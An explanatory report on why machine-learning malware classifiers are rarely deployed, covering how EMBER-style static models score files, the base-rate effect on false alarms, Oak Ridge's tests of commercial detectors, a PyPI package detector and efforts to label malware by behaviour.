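# Why machine-learning malware classifiers seldom reach deployment

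## What does a learned malware classifier do, and where does it sit in a company's defences?

Malware is software written to do harm on a computer, for example by destroying data or stealing passwords. Antivirus products have long recognised it by signatures, which are fixed patterns that identify known malware. An analyst finds a pattern in a malicious file that harmless files do not share, and the vendor sends the pattern to customers, whose antivirus products check new files against the growing list. Signatures seldom raise false alarms. But each one is specific to the malware it came from, and writing them takes skilled labour, as Raff and Nicholas (2020) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*. Attackers, meanwhile, can produce variants with very little effort. In its 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling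 for Desktops and Laptops*, the US standards agency NIST described toolkits that let even unskilled attackers customise their malware, down to a unique attack for each victim, and concluded that defences based largely on signatures cannot keep up.

A malware classifier is a model that learns from files with known labels and then labels files that nobody has examined, so it isn't limited to a list of known malware. Unexamined files are common. Raff and Nicholas cite a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of the applications appeared on only one machine.

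Malware classification can mean two different jobs. Detection means deciding whether a file is malicious or benign (harmless). The other job is naming the family, or group of related programs, to which a file already presumed malicious belongs. Conficker, a family common in 2008 and 2009, went through five major revisions, and an analyst who learns that a new file is Conficker can skip most of the work. Each job has a well-known public benchmark. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) introduced a collection of features from 1.1 million Windows programs for detection. *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (Ronen, Radu and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in naming families, with more than 20,000 malicious files from nine families and no benign files.

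Research papers routinely report detecting over 99% of the malware in a standard collection with very few false alarms, as Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. But few of the published models appear to have been used to defend a real network, although antivirus companies do build their own learned models into their products.

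### From file to score

Anderson and Roth print the record of one real program from their collection, and it illustrates the steps. The program is small, at 33,334 bytes, and first appeared in January 2017. Suppose an employee receives it as an email attachment.

The first step is to extract features, which are measurements of the file. Software reads the file without running it, which is called static analysis. Windows programs follow a standard layout, the Portable Executable (PE) format, in which headers describe the file and sections hold its code and data. This program's headers list 41 imported functions, which are ready-made pieces of code from Windows or other libraries. It has no digital signature from a publisher. Its code section is 3,584 bytes long and has an entropy of 6.37 on a scale from 0 to 8. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, and compressed or encrypted code comes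 close to 8. The file contains 170 stretches of readable text, about eight characters long on average, and none is a web address. Almost all of these features describe how the file was built rather than what the program would do.

The next step is to convert the file's features into numbers. A model needs a list of the same length for every file, but one program may import 41 functions and another 400. Anderson and Roth solve this with feature hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns the name of each imported function to one of 1,024 slots, so a list of any length takes up the same space. Two names can land in the same slot, which loses a little information. Every file ends up as a row of 2,351 numbers.

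The model is a set of 100 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers, such as whether the entropy of the code section is above 7, and every path through it ends in a small positive or negative value. Training builds the trees one after another from 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. To score a new file, the software adds up the values from all the trees and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. On a 2015 laptop, converting the files took 20 hours and training took another three.

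To turn scores into alarms, somebody has to choose a threshold, and the product flags every file that scores at or above it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed malware. Anderson and Roth give 0.871 as one workable setting. The score would be the only evidence about the employee's attachment, because the program is one of 300,000 that Anderson and Roth left without a label.

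The labels on the other files come from other antivirus products. An expert can need around ten hours to characterise a single malicious file, according to an estimate that Raff and Nicholas cite, so nobody labels 600,000 of them by hand. Researchers use VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service inspects each upload with over 70 antivirus scanners and website blocklists. It only aggregates their findings, and it shares the results with the participating companies. The sample file report in VirusTotal's *Reports* shows that 44 of 60 engines flagged the file as harmful, and then lists each engine's finding.

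A rule turns such counts into labels. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to the EMBER dataset with 3.2 million files. It labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and benign if none did on a new scan a month or more after the first upload, and it discards files in between. Family names are less consistent across products. In the paper's sample report, for an invented file, Microsoft's engine calls the family Nemucod and another company's engine calls it Cryxos.

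### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that a company's computers meet 10,100 new files, of which 100 are malicious, and that the model performs there as it did on EMBER's test files. (That is a generous assumption.) At the threshold of 0.871 it detected about 93% of the malware and wrongly flagged just under 0.1% of the benign files, which gives these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
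| Malicious files | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Benign files | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of malicious files that the model flags, here 93 out of 100, or 93%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 93 out of 103, or about 90%. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure that is high only if both are high. It is twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.92 here.

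The model's accuracy, the share of all files it classifies correctly, is 99.8%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.0% on the same files.

Lowering the threshold until the false-positive rate reaches 1% raises the detection rate on EMBER to 98%. In the company, the model then catches 98 malicious files instead of 93, but it also flags 100 benign ones. Precision drops from 90% to 49%, so slightly more than half of all alarms are false. On EMBER's own test set, which holds 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files, the same model with the same threshold has a precision of 99%. Only the mix of files differs. Statisticians call ignoring this effect the base-rate fallacy. The effect explains why the tolerable false-positive rate is so much lower than a newcomer would guess. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks require a rate below 0.1%. The effect also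 means that a score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90% chance that the file is malicious, at least when half of the model's training files were malware.

Unlike the figures so far, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a chosen threshold. The curve, called the ROC curve, plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area beneath it is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to their use in practice, because most of the area lies over false-positive rates that no company would accept. Anderson and Roth report an AUC of 0.999 on EMBER, and Joyce and colleagues report 0.995 for a similar model on EMBER2024. Although these values differ by only 0.004, at a false-positive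 rate of 1% the first model missed 1.8% of the malware and the second missed 5.5%, about three times as much.

### The chain at the endpoint

An endpoint is a computer in real use, such as an employee's laptop. The product that guards it does not rely on a single model. The exact designs are trade secrets, but Kaya and colleagues piece together a simplified version of the usual chain from vendors' public documents.

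When the attachment arrives, the product first compares it with blocklists (lists of files and addresses already known to be bad) and with signatures. These checks are quick, and a match is nearly always right. If neither finds a match, a static model like the one above scores the file. The model is less precise than these checks, but it also works before the program runs, so a correct alarm prevents any damage. For most files, the product decides by this stage whether to block them or let them run.

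The remaining files reach the last stage, which begins only when the employee opens the attachment. The product then monitors the running program and records its actions in order, such as opening files and starting other programs. A behavioural model scores this record, called a trace. After an alarm, the product can quarantine the program or delete its files, but by then the malware is already active on the employee's computer. Each stage receives only the files that earlier stages left undecided, so the behavioural model never scores the easy cases.

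Dynamic analysis means examining a program by running it. Researchers and vendors mostly do this in a sandbox, an isolated machine where a suspicious program can do no harm while software records its actions. Sandboxes produce these records, called traces, in bulk, which makes them convenient for training classifiers. Kaya and colleagues argue that sandboxes are too slow for live decisions at the endpoint, since nobody will wait for a sandbox run before opening an attachment.

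Microsoft's Defender Antivirus suggests that this is a little too strong. According to Microsoft's documentation, the program first runs checks on the computer itself. If these give no clear verdict, it sends a short description of the file to Microsoft's cloud service, which often decides within milliseconds. If doubt remains, the service can request the file itself and run it in a sandbox, and the user may have to wait a moment for the file to open. Presumably the delay is bearable because so few files reach this stage. The sandbox supplements the monitoring of running programs.

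Real products also have more parts than the three-stage picture shows. Microsoft lists sixteen detection engines for Defender, eight on the computer and eight in the cloud, and half of them have "ML" in their names. The antivirus company Kaspersky described a similar order in 2025, with static analysis as the first layer and behavioural monitoring as the second. Its static layer uses large sets of decision trees, the same general kind of model as the EMBER baseline, and the company says one of these models detects tens of thousands of malicious files every day. Antivirus products therefore do use learned classifiers, whether or not the models in the research literature are deployed.

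### The people who receive the alerts

A product can quarantine a file automatically. It can also raise an alert, which in a larger organisation goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. A central system collects alerts from malware detectors, network monitors and other tools.

Security analysts usually work in three tiers, which Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Tier 1 does triage, the first pass through the alerts. These analysts are often junior, and they separate alerts that deserve further investigation from false positives, according to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025). Tier 2 investigates the incidents that Tier 1 passes on. Tier 3 searches for attackers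 whom no alert has revealed and does forensic work, reconstructing attacks from the evidence left behind. Some centres add a fourth tier to manage the other three.

Most alerts that reach Tier 1 are false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large centre where only about one in ten thousand daily alerts had any link to a real attack. Analysts start to cope with that load in risky ways, such as suppressing whole classes of alert or trusting a tool's severity score.

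A malware analyst does a different job from an alert analyst, who decides whether an alert matters and may never open the file behind it. The malware analyst takes the file apart, using static and dynamic analysis, to find out how it works. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) places this work in Tier 3. It is often done outside the customer's own SOC. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 malware analysts from 18 companies for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*. Most worked for technology firms, and some wrote reports for clients. Their most common aim was to extract the malicious behaviour from a sample. One wanted to know which files a program drops or modifies, whether it changes the Windows registry (the database of system settings), and what domain or address it contacts.

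## Is it true that learned malware classifiers are seldom used?

Smith, Carbajal and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, write in *Mind the Gap* (2020) that they see "few, if any, high-impact ML techniques in deployed systems", although researchers keep reporting successes. The paper later states more firmly, as a finding, that deployments use little machine learning. It adds that security staff who do have a learned model often disregard its output or check it by hand, in which case the model saves them no labour.

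No survey of products or security teams backs the claim that learned malware classifiers are seldom used. Smith and colleagues reviewed the public datasets that researchers use to train these classifiers, and concluded that the datasets are too easy and contain too little information about what programs do. They also cite similar earlier complaints, such as Sommer and Paxson's about network intrusion detection, and work through one case of their own.

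That case concerned the Windows registry, where malware often adds an entry so that it restarts at every reboot. Smith and colleagues had about 136,000 distinct entries, collected over two years from machines on a corporate network, and another 200 from malware run in a sandbox. At first they labelled an entry benign if it occurred on many machines and malicious if the malware had modified it. A model trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.99, but a crude rule that only checked whether the words "windows", "system" and "program" were missing reached 0.85. The model had largely learned to distinguish the system's own folders from others. Smith and colleagues then labelled all entries benign unless the malware had modified them. The crude rule's AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, while the model still reached 0.96, which they also considered optimistic.

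The case is good evidence that a high score can mislead, and a misleading score is a plausible reason for a company not to deploy a model. But the case isn't evidence of what companies have installed. Smith and colleagues assume that learned models are little used and look for the cause.

### What one vendor says it ships

Antivirus vendors say they do use learned classifiers. Microsoft says it runs a set of lightweight models on the customer's computer, which classify a file within milliseconds. Some of them handle only one type of file. The larger models run in the cloud because they need more memory and computing power than a laptop can spare.

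An older account by Microsoft lists what the computer sends to those cloud models. The list includes the file's size, entropy and number of sections, which resemble the EMBER record of the previous section. It goes beyond that record by including which tool compressed or disguised the program, how the code behaved during emulation (a brief simulated run), and "fuzzy hashes", which are fingerprints that stay similar when two files are nearly alike. The cloud models combine all this with Microsoft's worldwide information about files and their reputation, and a university group with a folder of labelled programs has no comparable data.

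In the system Microsoft describes, a further layer of models combines the outputs of several cloud models into one verdict. Some of the cloud models specialise in a file type, others in a kind of feature, and some are designed to resist evasion. Microsoft also uses more traditional tools, including generic patterns for common malware and analysis of behaviour on the computer itself. A typical published classifier, which reads one file and returns one score, would be at most one component of this system.

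These descriptions come from the product's seller. They establish that the learned models exist, which refutes the most literal form of the Sandia claim, but it would take an outside test to show how much the models add.

### The Oak Ridge test

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, ran such a test to inform the Navy's purchasing. *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The test took place at the National Cyber Range in Florida, probably between 22 July and 16 August 2019. *ORNL researchers help Navy as battle shifts from sea to cyberspace* (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2019) gives those dates for a very similar exercise there. The tools are therefore more than seven years old.

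The four detectors all came from well-known companies that agreed to take part on condition of anonymity. Two ran on the endpoint. One of these relied on signatures, and the other, according to its maker, used only a learned model. The other two detectors monitored network traffic and rebuilt files from it. One used static analysis, combining a learned model with some signature-based components. The other ran each file in a sandbox and gave the results to a learned model.

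Bridges and colleagues sent 3,536 files through the network, 2,554 of them malicious and 982 benign. Most of the malware came from a public collection and included Windows programs, Office documents, PDFs and Java archives. For a new "zero-day" group, the testers had 403 malicious programs made and kept off the internet, so no vendor could have seen them. A second new group contained 199 polyglots, files that are valid as more than one type, and each of these was both an ordinary image and a malicious Java program.

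| Tool | Precision | Malware detected | Zero-day programs detected | False alarms (982 benign files) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, signatures | 100% | 34% | 3.5% | 0 |
| Endpoint, learned | 97% | 34% | 49% | 29 |
| Network, learned, static | 96% | 55% | 40% | 63 |
| Network, learned, sandbox | 99.5% | 54% | 55% | 7 |

None of the four tools found much more than half of the malware, and together they missed a third of it. None flagged any polyglots. Bridges and colleagues suspect that each tool identifies a file's type, then applies the checks for that type, and so misses files with two types.

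The two endpoint tools have the same overall detection rate, but their strengths differ. The learned tool flagged no Office documents, PDFs or Java archives. It did much better than the signature tool on Windows programs, catching 86% of the familiar 32-bit malware compared with 51%, and 78% of the 64-bit malware compared with 23%. Because of these differences, the two tools together caught more than either did alone, 57%.

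The precision figures are high partly because 72% of the test files were malicious. Bridges and colleagues assume a more realistic share of 1.16% in their cost estimates. At that share, the same error rates would give the learned endpoint tool a precision of about 12%, the static network tool 9% and the sandbox tool 47%. These estimates are probably too low, since the testers deliberately included "tricky" benign programs that an earlier research tool had often misjudged. However, the signature tool raised no false alarms on these programs.

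### Why the signature tool came out cheapest

To rank the tools, Bridges and colleagues estimated what each would cost an organisation with 1,000 networked machines that meets 125,000 files a year. The model adds up licences and upkeep, the work that alerts cause, and the damage that malware does. Every alert costs about $70, for an hour of an analyst's time, and a correct one costs another $280 for the response. Malware that nobody detects does $2,000 of damage. If a tool detects it after *t* minutes, the damage so far is

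$2,000 × 2^(−(15/*t*)²)

Under the formula, damage is close to zero in the first few minutes, reaches half its maximum after 15 minutes and then levels off. The sandbox tool took 17 minutes on average in the main test, by which time the damage would be about $1,190. Adding $350 of staff time brings the cost of a typical detection to about $1,540, not much less than the cost of a miss.

On these assumptions, the signature tool was the cheapest, at $2.10 million for the first year. The static network tool came to $2.18 million, the sandbox tool to $2.28 million and the learned endpoint tool to $2.39 million. Having no detector would cost $2.94 million, so even the signature tool saved less than a third of that. A perfect detector would bring the cost down to $0.55 million.

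The two endpoint tools missed about the same amount of malware, so the $294,000 difference in their costs comes mostly from false alarms, which account for about $256,000. A more expensive licence explains most of the rest. The exact amount depends on those tricky benign files, but without any false alarms the learned tool would still have cost somewhat more.

The ranking changes if new malware does more harm than old. Learned tools save a lot of money when more than a couple of percent of malicious files are zero-days, polyglots or imitations of an advanced attacker's work, and missing one costs far more than $2,000. Bridges and colleagues more or less concede that nobody knows the right figures for a given company, and they advise pairing a signature tool with a learned one, as vendors already do in their products.

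The test provides only limited evidence about those products. The range had no internet connection, which ruled out any tool that consults its vendor's cloud, including much of what Microsoft describes. The test also lacked signature-based network tools. The testers set every tool to raise alerts without blocking anything, and they did not open the files on the endpoint, so products could not detect malware by watching it run.

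A second test, by some of the same researchers, removed the last of these limits. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports on a Navy contest with 100,000 files, half of them malicious. The team put each file on a fresh virtual machine, left it there for about 90 seconds and then ran it for about as long. Four vendors entered learned endpoint detectors. For comparison, the team added two signature tools, a network tool and a stand-alone learned model from another company. Precision was again nearly perfect on this even mix of files, and detection rates ranged from 45% to 79%. On roughly 1,000 zero-day programs, the six learned tools detected between 28% and 60%, and the two signature tools detected about 4%.

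A signature tool still had the lowest cost again, because it caught 65% of all the malware while the four contestants caught about half or less. Learned tools would start to overtake both signature tools if 1% of malware were zero-days and each missed zero-day could cost about $35,500. The contest had no internet connection either. Bridges and colleagues did not verify that the malware ran properly or that every file was labeled correctly.

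### Why commercial tests look so different

Companies that test antivirus products publish far better results. Bridges and colleagues note that in April 2022 the testing company AV-TEST gave all twenty products at least 5.5 points out of 6 and reported that the industry detected 99.8% of zero-day files on average. Recent results are similar. AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025) reports that 15 products blocked an average of 100% of 401 malware samples. A forum post titled *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) relays scores from a test with 400 cases, in which Microsoft Defender blocked 99% with no false alarms and an ESET product blocked 98.5% with two.

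Both sets of results can be correct, because the tests differ. Commercial testers try to reproduce a customer's experience. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), for instance, the testers run the malicious files, so the product has a chance to stop them by their behaviour. The choice of malware also affects the scores. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) cautions that a score of 100% only means that a product blocked all the widespread samples in the test, and vendors have had a chance to study widespread malware. Oak Ridge, by contrast, cut the products off from their vendors and added files that nobody had seen.

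A company with cloud-connected products can therefore expect better protection than Oak Ridge measured, at least against common malware. A score near 100% offers little assurance against an attacker who writes new malware for the attack. Bridges and colleagues also complain that the commercial tests are so easy that they don't separate good products from mediocre ones. Nor do the tests show whether a signature or a learned model blocked the malware, because they score the product as a whole.

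### A published detector on live data

The tools at Oak Ridge were commercial products, and their designs are secret. A published model has recently been used in a neighbouring field, the detection of malicious Python packages. Python programmers download ready-made packages of code from a public repository called PyPI, and attackers upload malicious packages there in the hope that somebody will install them. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that they built for these packages and tried for two kinds of user.

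Like the EMBER baseline, it is a static model made of many decision trees. Its features include counts of 215 functions that attackers often need, such as those that open network connections or run system commands. Other features record suspicious sequences of these functions, such as collecting information about the computer and later contacting the network, which matches a pattern for stealing data. Montaruli and colleagues also disguised malicious packages and included them in the training set to prepare the model for attempts to evade it.

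The volunteers and staff who maintain PyPI have about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, according to interviews that the paper cites. PyPI introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues therefore set the threshold for these users at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Over 37 days in spring 2025, the model examined 91,949 new releases, of which 216 were malicious. It caught 92 of these, missed the other 57%, and raised 81 false alarms. Maintainers would have received about five alerts a day, slightly more than half of them correct.

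A company that merely uses Python packages is in a different position, since it needs to watch only the ones in its own products. A multinational software company supplied a list of 584. For this case the researchers started from the detection rate they wanted, 90%, and accepted the false-positive rate that came with it on the PyPI data, which was 10%. On PyPI's whole stream that setting would have produced 9,152 false alarms, or nearly 250 a day. The company's packages had only 1,596 releases in the same 37 days, and the model wrongly flagged 46 of them, a little over one a day. (That is 3% rather than 10%, presumably because the packages a large company relies on look less suspicious than the average upload.)

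Choosing the threshold by the reviewers' available time is sensible, and much closer to practice than reporting accuracy on a balanced test set. But the results are less conclusive than Montaruli and colleagues suggest. They estimate that PyPI's maintainers would need 15 minutes a week, at a minute per alert, but this counts only the false alarms. Maintainers would have to review every alert to find out which are false, which would take about 33 minutes and exceed the time budget. In the company's case, no package was malicious during the trial, so the trial measured how much work the alarms created but not their benefit. The model also did worse on live data. In an earlier trial on 80 days of PyPI releases, it caught 69% of malicious packages at a false-positive rate of 1%, down from about 95% on its benchmark.

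This is not quite adoption either, because Montaruli and colleagues ran the model themselves, found 346 malicious packages, and reported them to the community. They do not report that PyPI or the company has taken over the model.

### Three meanings of "used"

Companies do use learned malware classifiers. Vendors were selling them by 2019, and four of those vendors entered a Navy contest that required machine learning. Smith and colleagues could reply that they wrote "high-impact", and that a model in a product may contribute little. That reply has some force for familiar malware, since signature tools won both of Oak Ridge's cost comparisons. It fails for new malware, because every learned tool in both tests caught at least six times as many zero-day programs as any signature tool did.

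Whether anyone defends a network with a published model is harder to establish. The PyPI trial comes closest, but the model's own developers ran it. Nobody seems to have counted such deployments, and because vendors keep their designs secret, a product could use a published model without outsiders knowing. Ideas do pass between research and industry. The first E in EMBER stands for Endgame, the security company where Anderson and Roth worked, and Kaspersky describes models of the same general kind as EMBER's baseline. The premise that published models seldom reach deployment is plausible, but it rests on a lack of known examples, not on a survey.

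Vendors' products routinely block files on a model's verdict without a human check. Microsoft says that Defender automatically blocks most new threats at first sight, and according to an earlier Microsoft account, its cloud models can allow or block a file before it runs. These decisions take milliseconds, too little time for an analyst to step in. Other alerts go to a person who must decide what they mean. After the 2019 exercise, Justin Beaver of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said that military analysts had found machine learning valuable but still had to verify the results, because unusual traffic isn't necessarily malicious. The PyPI detector also leaves every alert to a reviewer. Microsoft is trying to automate part of this checking with Project Ire, an agent built on language models. A later section uses interviews with security staff to describe more fully how they treat such alerts.

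## What do analysts need to know that a malicious-or-benign score does not tell them?

In *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues describe two parts of malware analysis: identifying whether a program is malicious and determining its capabilities. A detector's score bears only on the first. Joyce, Raff and colleagues (2023) observe in *MalDICT* that earlier work on malware classification deals almost exclusively with detecting malware and naming its family. Some newer datasets continue the pattern. *RawMal-TF* (2025), for instance, labels malware by general type and family. Security staff want to know what a file does, and Smith and colleagues consider researchers' focus on what it is one reason for the poor uptake of learned models.

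### What malware analysts produce

Somebody usually suspects a file before it reaches a malware analyst. The analysts Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed got their files from clients, incident responders and security products, and many added samples from public collections. They set priorities by using automated checks to compare each file with known malware, and gave variants of known families lower priority. Most began work on the remaining files by running the program in a sandbox or by extracting readable text and other easy clues. If the program did nothing when it ran, they often took its code apart. Most analysts got through 5 to 20 samples a week.

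Yong Wong and colleagues could determine the main aim of 20 of the 21 analysts. Only one mainly compiled blocklists. Eight extracted malicious behaviour, seven tracked attackers' methods across campaigns, two wrote reports and two sorted malware into families.

Analysts pass their results to other people, who act on them. One analyst's readers want to know whether the malware can log keystrokes or take screenshots. Another analyst writes rules that match the files and registry keys a program creates, because one rule can catch several related samples. Another passes the malware's techniques to a threat-intelligence team, which looks for attacks by the same group. One reproduces the techniques in a test environment and switches on defences to see whether they stop the malware.

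*What do malware analysts want from academia?* (Botacin, 2024) reports similar results from a newer, 31-question survey of another 21 professionals. Nineteen write reports and twelve write signatures. None has a fully automated process, and ten do mostly manual work. One said that public sandboxes "work for detection but not for response". Observing a single suspicious action may be enough to detect malware, but people who clean up after an attack need to understand more of the program.

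Both studies are small, and both deliberately recruited people whose job is to analyze malware, who naturally want more than a verdict. The studies can't show how many others in security would be satisfied with a verdict alone.

Knowing a sample's family helps analysts tell whether the sample is a variant of known malware. Fourteen of the analysts whom Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed found this hard to determine, and eleven of Botacin's respondents often received variants of malware they had analysed before. But naming the family is still hard when there are many families. Joyce and colleagues trained a model on the EMBER2024 dataset to distinguish 2,358 families, and it named the right one for 68% of the test files. It did best on common families, and its F1 score was only 0.44 when every family counted equally. Even a correct name helps only if somebody has already described the family.

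### One file, described twice

Suppose an employee receives an attachment and the static model from the first section scores it 0.93. That is above the threshold of 0.871, so the product quarantines the file and raises an alert. The score also lets the security team prioritize this alert over one that scored 0.88. It supports no other decision. A program that shows unwanted advertisements and one that steals passwords could both score 0.93, although they call for very different responses.

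Now suppose that an analyst examines the same file and lists four behaviours. (The file is invented, but such findings are typical.)

| What the program can do | What the security team can do about it |
|---|---|
| Adds a registry entry that starts it at every login | Delete the entry along with the file, and search other computers for the same entry |
| Records keystrokes | Change the passwords that the employee has typed since the program first ran |
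| Sends data to a fixed web address | Block the address, and search network logs for other computers that contacted it |
| Checks whether it is in a virtual machine | Distrust a sandbox run in which it did nothing |

The list is far more useful to a team that has to clean up, but it describes what the program can do, and the team also needs to know what it did. Nobody needs to change a password if the product blocked the attachment before it ran, but if it ran for a week, the team has to know what was on the screen and which files it read. The team can learn that only from computer and network records, so the analyst would still have work to do even with a perfect behaviour classifier.

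### Sommer and Paxson's six difficulties

In 2010, before today's malware benchmarks existed, Sommer and Paxson asked why machine-learning detectors of network intrusions were common in research but rare in real networks. They were writing mainly about anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever differs. Smith and colleagues condense Sommer and Paxson's answer into six difficulties, most of which also apply to detecting malware files.

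Machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences, which is only partly a problem for malware classifiers. An anomaly detector has to find attacks it has no examples of, whereas a malware classifier trains on both malicious and benign files and is suited to recognizing new variants of known families. It still has difficulty with malware that resembles nothing in its training data.

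Errors do serious harm in both malware detection and network intrusion detection, whereas an online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, and benign programs vary at least as much. Most benign programs are also rare.

Sound evaluation is hard in both network security and malware detection, though for somewhat different reasons. Network traffic contains private data, while legal restrictions prevent researchers from sharing many benign programs. Both fields also face opponents who adapt. Malware authors may adapt more easily than network attackers, since they can test a file against antivirus products before they send it.

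The remaining difficulty is the semantic gap between a detector's results and what they mean to the people who run the network. An anomaly detector may flag a computer's traffic as unusual, but the operator must then find out whether the cause is an intruder or a new backup program. An analyst given the score of 0.93 must do much the same work to find out what it means.

Smith and colleagues use "semantic gap" more broadly, to mean the difference between how a model's data describe a program and how analysts describe it. They think the problem starts with the model's features and labels. If they are right, adding an explanation to the score won't be enough, because any explanation of a score from a model trained on byte counts can only be in terms of byte counts.

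### Software that is neither clearly malicious nor clearly harmless

A malicious-or-benign score also assumes that every program belongs in one of two classes. In MalDICT, Joyce and colleagues processed antivirus reports on about 40 million files from a malware collection. The ten most common terms for behaviour included "riskware", "adware" and "PUA" (potentially unwanted application). Adware shows advertisements, often with little regard for the user's wishes. Riskware is legitimate software that attackers can misuse, such as a program for controlling a computer remotely.

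Nobody can tell intent from code alone. A company's help desk and an intruder may install the same remote-control program. A classifier that reads only the file must give both copies the same score, which will be wrong for one of them. To tell the two cases apart, analysts need to know who installed the program and whether the computer's owner agreed.

Watching the program run doesn't remove the problem, because both copies can perform the same actions. Malware also does many harmless things, and sometimes starts legitimate programs to hide among them. One analyst told Yong Wong and colleagues that reading a sandbox's output requires a good idea of what Windows and Adobe programs normally do. Analysts can also lack context about a sample. A third of Botacin's respondents did not know where the samples they analysed had been collected.

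Dataset builders often avoid these cases by discarding files on which antivirus products disagree, as in EMBER2024. Smith and colleagues would include them. That would make the data more realistic, but someone would still have to label the files, and the right label for dual-use software depends on the company.

A list of behaviours does not establish intent either, but it lets a company apply its own policy, for example that only the IT department may run remote-control software. A single score mixes that policy question with the opinions of the antivirus vendors whose labels trained the model.

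### A common vocabulary for behaviour

People have to agree on names for behaviours before models can report them. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. It distinguishes tactics, which are an attacker's aims, from techniques, which are ways of achieving them. For example, persistence, or keeping a foothold on a computer, is a tactic, and scheduling a task that restarts the malware is one technique for achieving it.

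ATT&CK covers whole intrusions, in which a malicious file may play only a small part. MITRE's *Malware Behavior Catalog* adapts it for people who analyse malware. Tactics become "objectives", and each objective has a list of behaviours, taken from ATT&CK's techniques where possible. The MAEC Project's *Malware Behavior Catalog* page also lists two objectives specific to malware analysis, resisting static analysis and resisting behavioural analysis. In the invented example, the registry entry falls under persistence, the check for a virtual machine under resisting behavioural analysis, and the keystroke recording under collection, which means gathering data from the victim.

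Smith and colleagues propose describing a behaviour at two levels. The upper level is its purpose, such as persistence, and the lower level is the steps that achieve it, at least partly in a fixed order. Different steps can serve the same purpose. For example, malware can persist by copying itself to the startup folder or by changing the registry. Scheduling a task, however, can serve persistence, code execution, or an attempt to gain more rights on the computer, so an analyst has to judge what a particular program uses the task for.

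That makes the mapping laborious. *Tackling ATT&CK*, a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, calls it a "genuinely challenging task", with hundreds of techniques and sub-techniques to choose from. The vocabulary also changes, so labels made for one version may need revision for a later one. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of mbc-markdown*, version 3.0 of the malware catalogue followed ATT&CK version 13.1, and the next release had to follow version 15.

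### Seven families, labelled by hand

Smith and colleagues tried the idea on the malware from Microsoft's family-classification contest. They reduced its nine classes to seven by merging two versions of one family, Kelihos, and dropping a category of disguised files whose real family nobody could determine. For each family, they collected security researchers' public reports on the malware and matched the behaviours described there to the catalogue's objectives and techniques. They labelled each family several times, settled disagreements by a kind of peer review, and then gave every file its family's labels.

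Their paper shows nine of the techniques as an example. Ramnit has six of them, including the theft of web sessions and of credentials stored in the browser. Gatak and Vundo have four each, Simda has two, Lollipop and Kelihos have one each, and Tracur has none. A missing technique is hard to interpret, because whoever wrote the threat report may not have looked for it or may not have bothered to mention it.

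Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the process takes a lot of human labour, is subjective, and produces errors when variants within a family differ. Copying a family's labels to each of its files also causes a more serious problem for machine learning. Only one of the seven families, Ramnit, has the label for stealing web sessions, so a model can predict that label perfectly by recognising Ramnit from any accidental feature its files share, without learning anything about web sessions.

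Process injection, running code inside another program, is a better candidate because Gatak, Ramnit and Vundo all have that label. But a model could still memorise the three families. It would be more convincing to train it on two of them and test whether it detects the technique in the third.

Smith and colleagues showed that people can label malware families by behaviour, but they did not train a classifier on the labels, so it remains unknown whether a model can learn behaviours from them. They expected the labels to help, partly because an earlier system had improved a model's performance by adding keywords from antivirus names. That is a reasonable hope, but those keywords were much coarser than the proposed labels.

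### Behaviour labels for millions of files

Later datasets are far larger because their builders took labels from the names that antivirus products give to files, rather than from threat reports. A name such as "TrojanDownloader:Win32/Nemucod" contains a behaviour (downloading other programs), a platform and a family. SOREL (2020) uses 11 behaviour tags, taken from such names, to label about 10 million malicious files. For MalDICT, Joyce and colleagues wrote a program that reads 882 name formats from 90 products, and used it to tag 4.3 million files with 75 behaviours and general categories. They later used the same program for EMBER2024.

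The first results looked good. SOREL's baseline model reached an AUC above 0.97 for every tag. The results on the two newer datasets are much worse:

| Dataset and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalDICT, neural network reading raw bytes | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| MalDICT, decision trees on EMBER features | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
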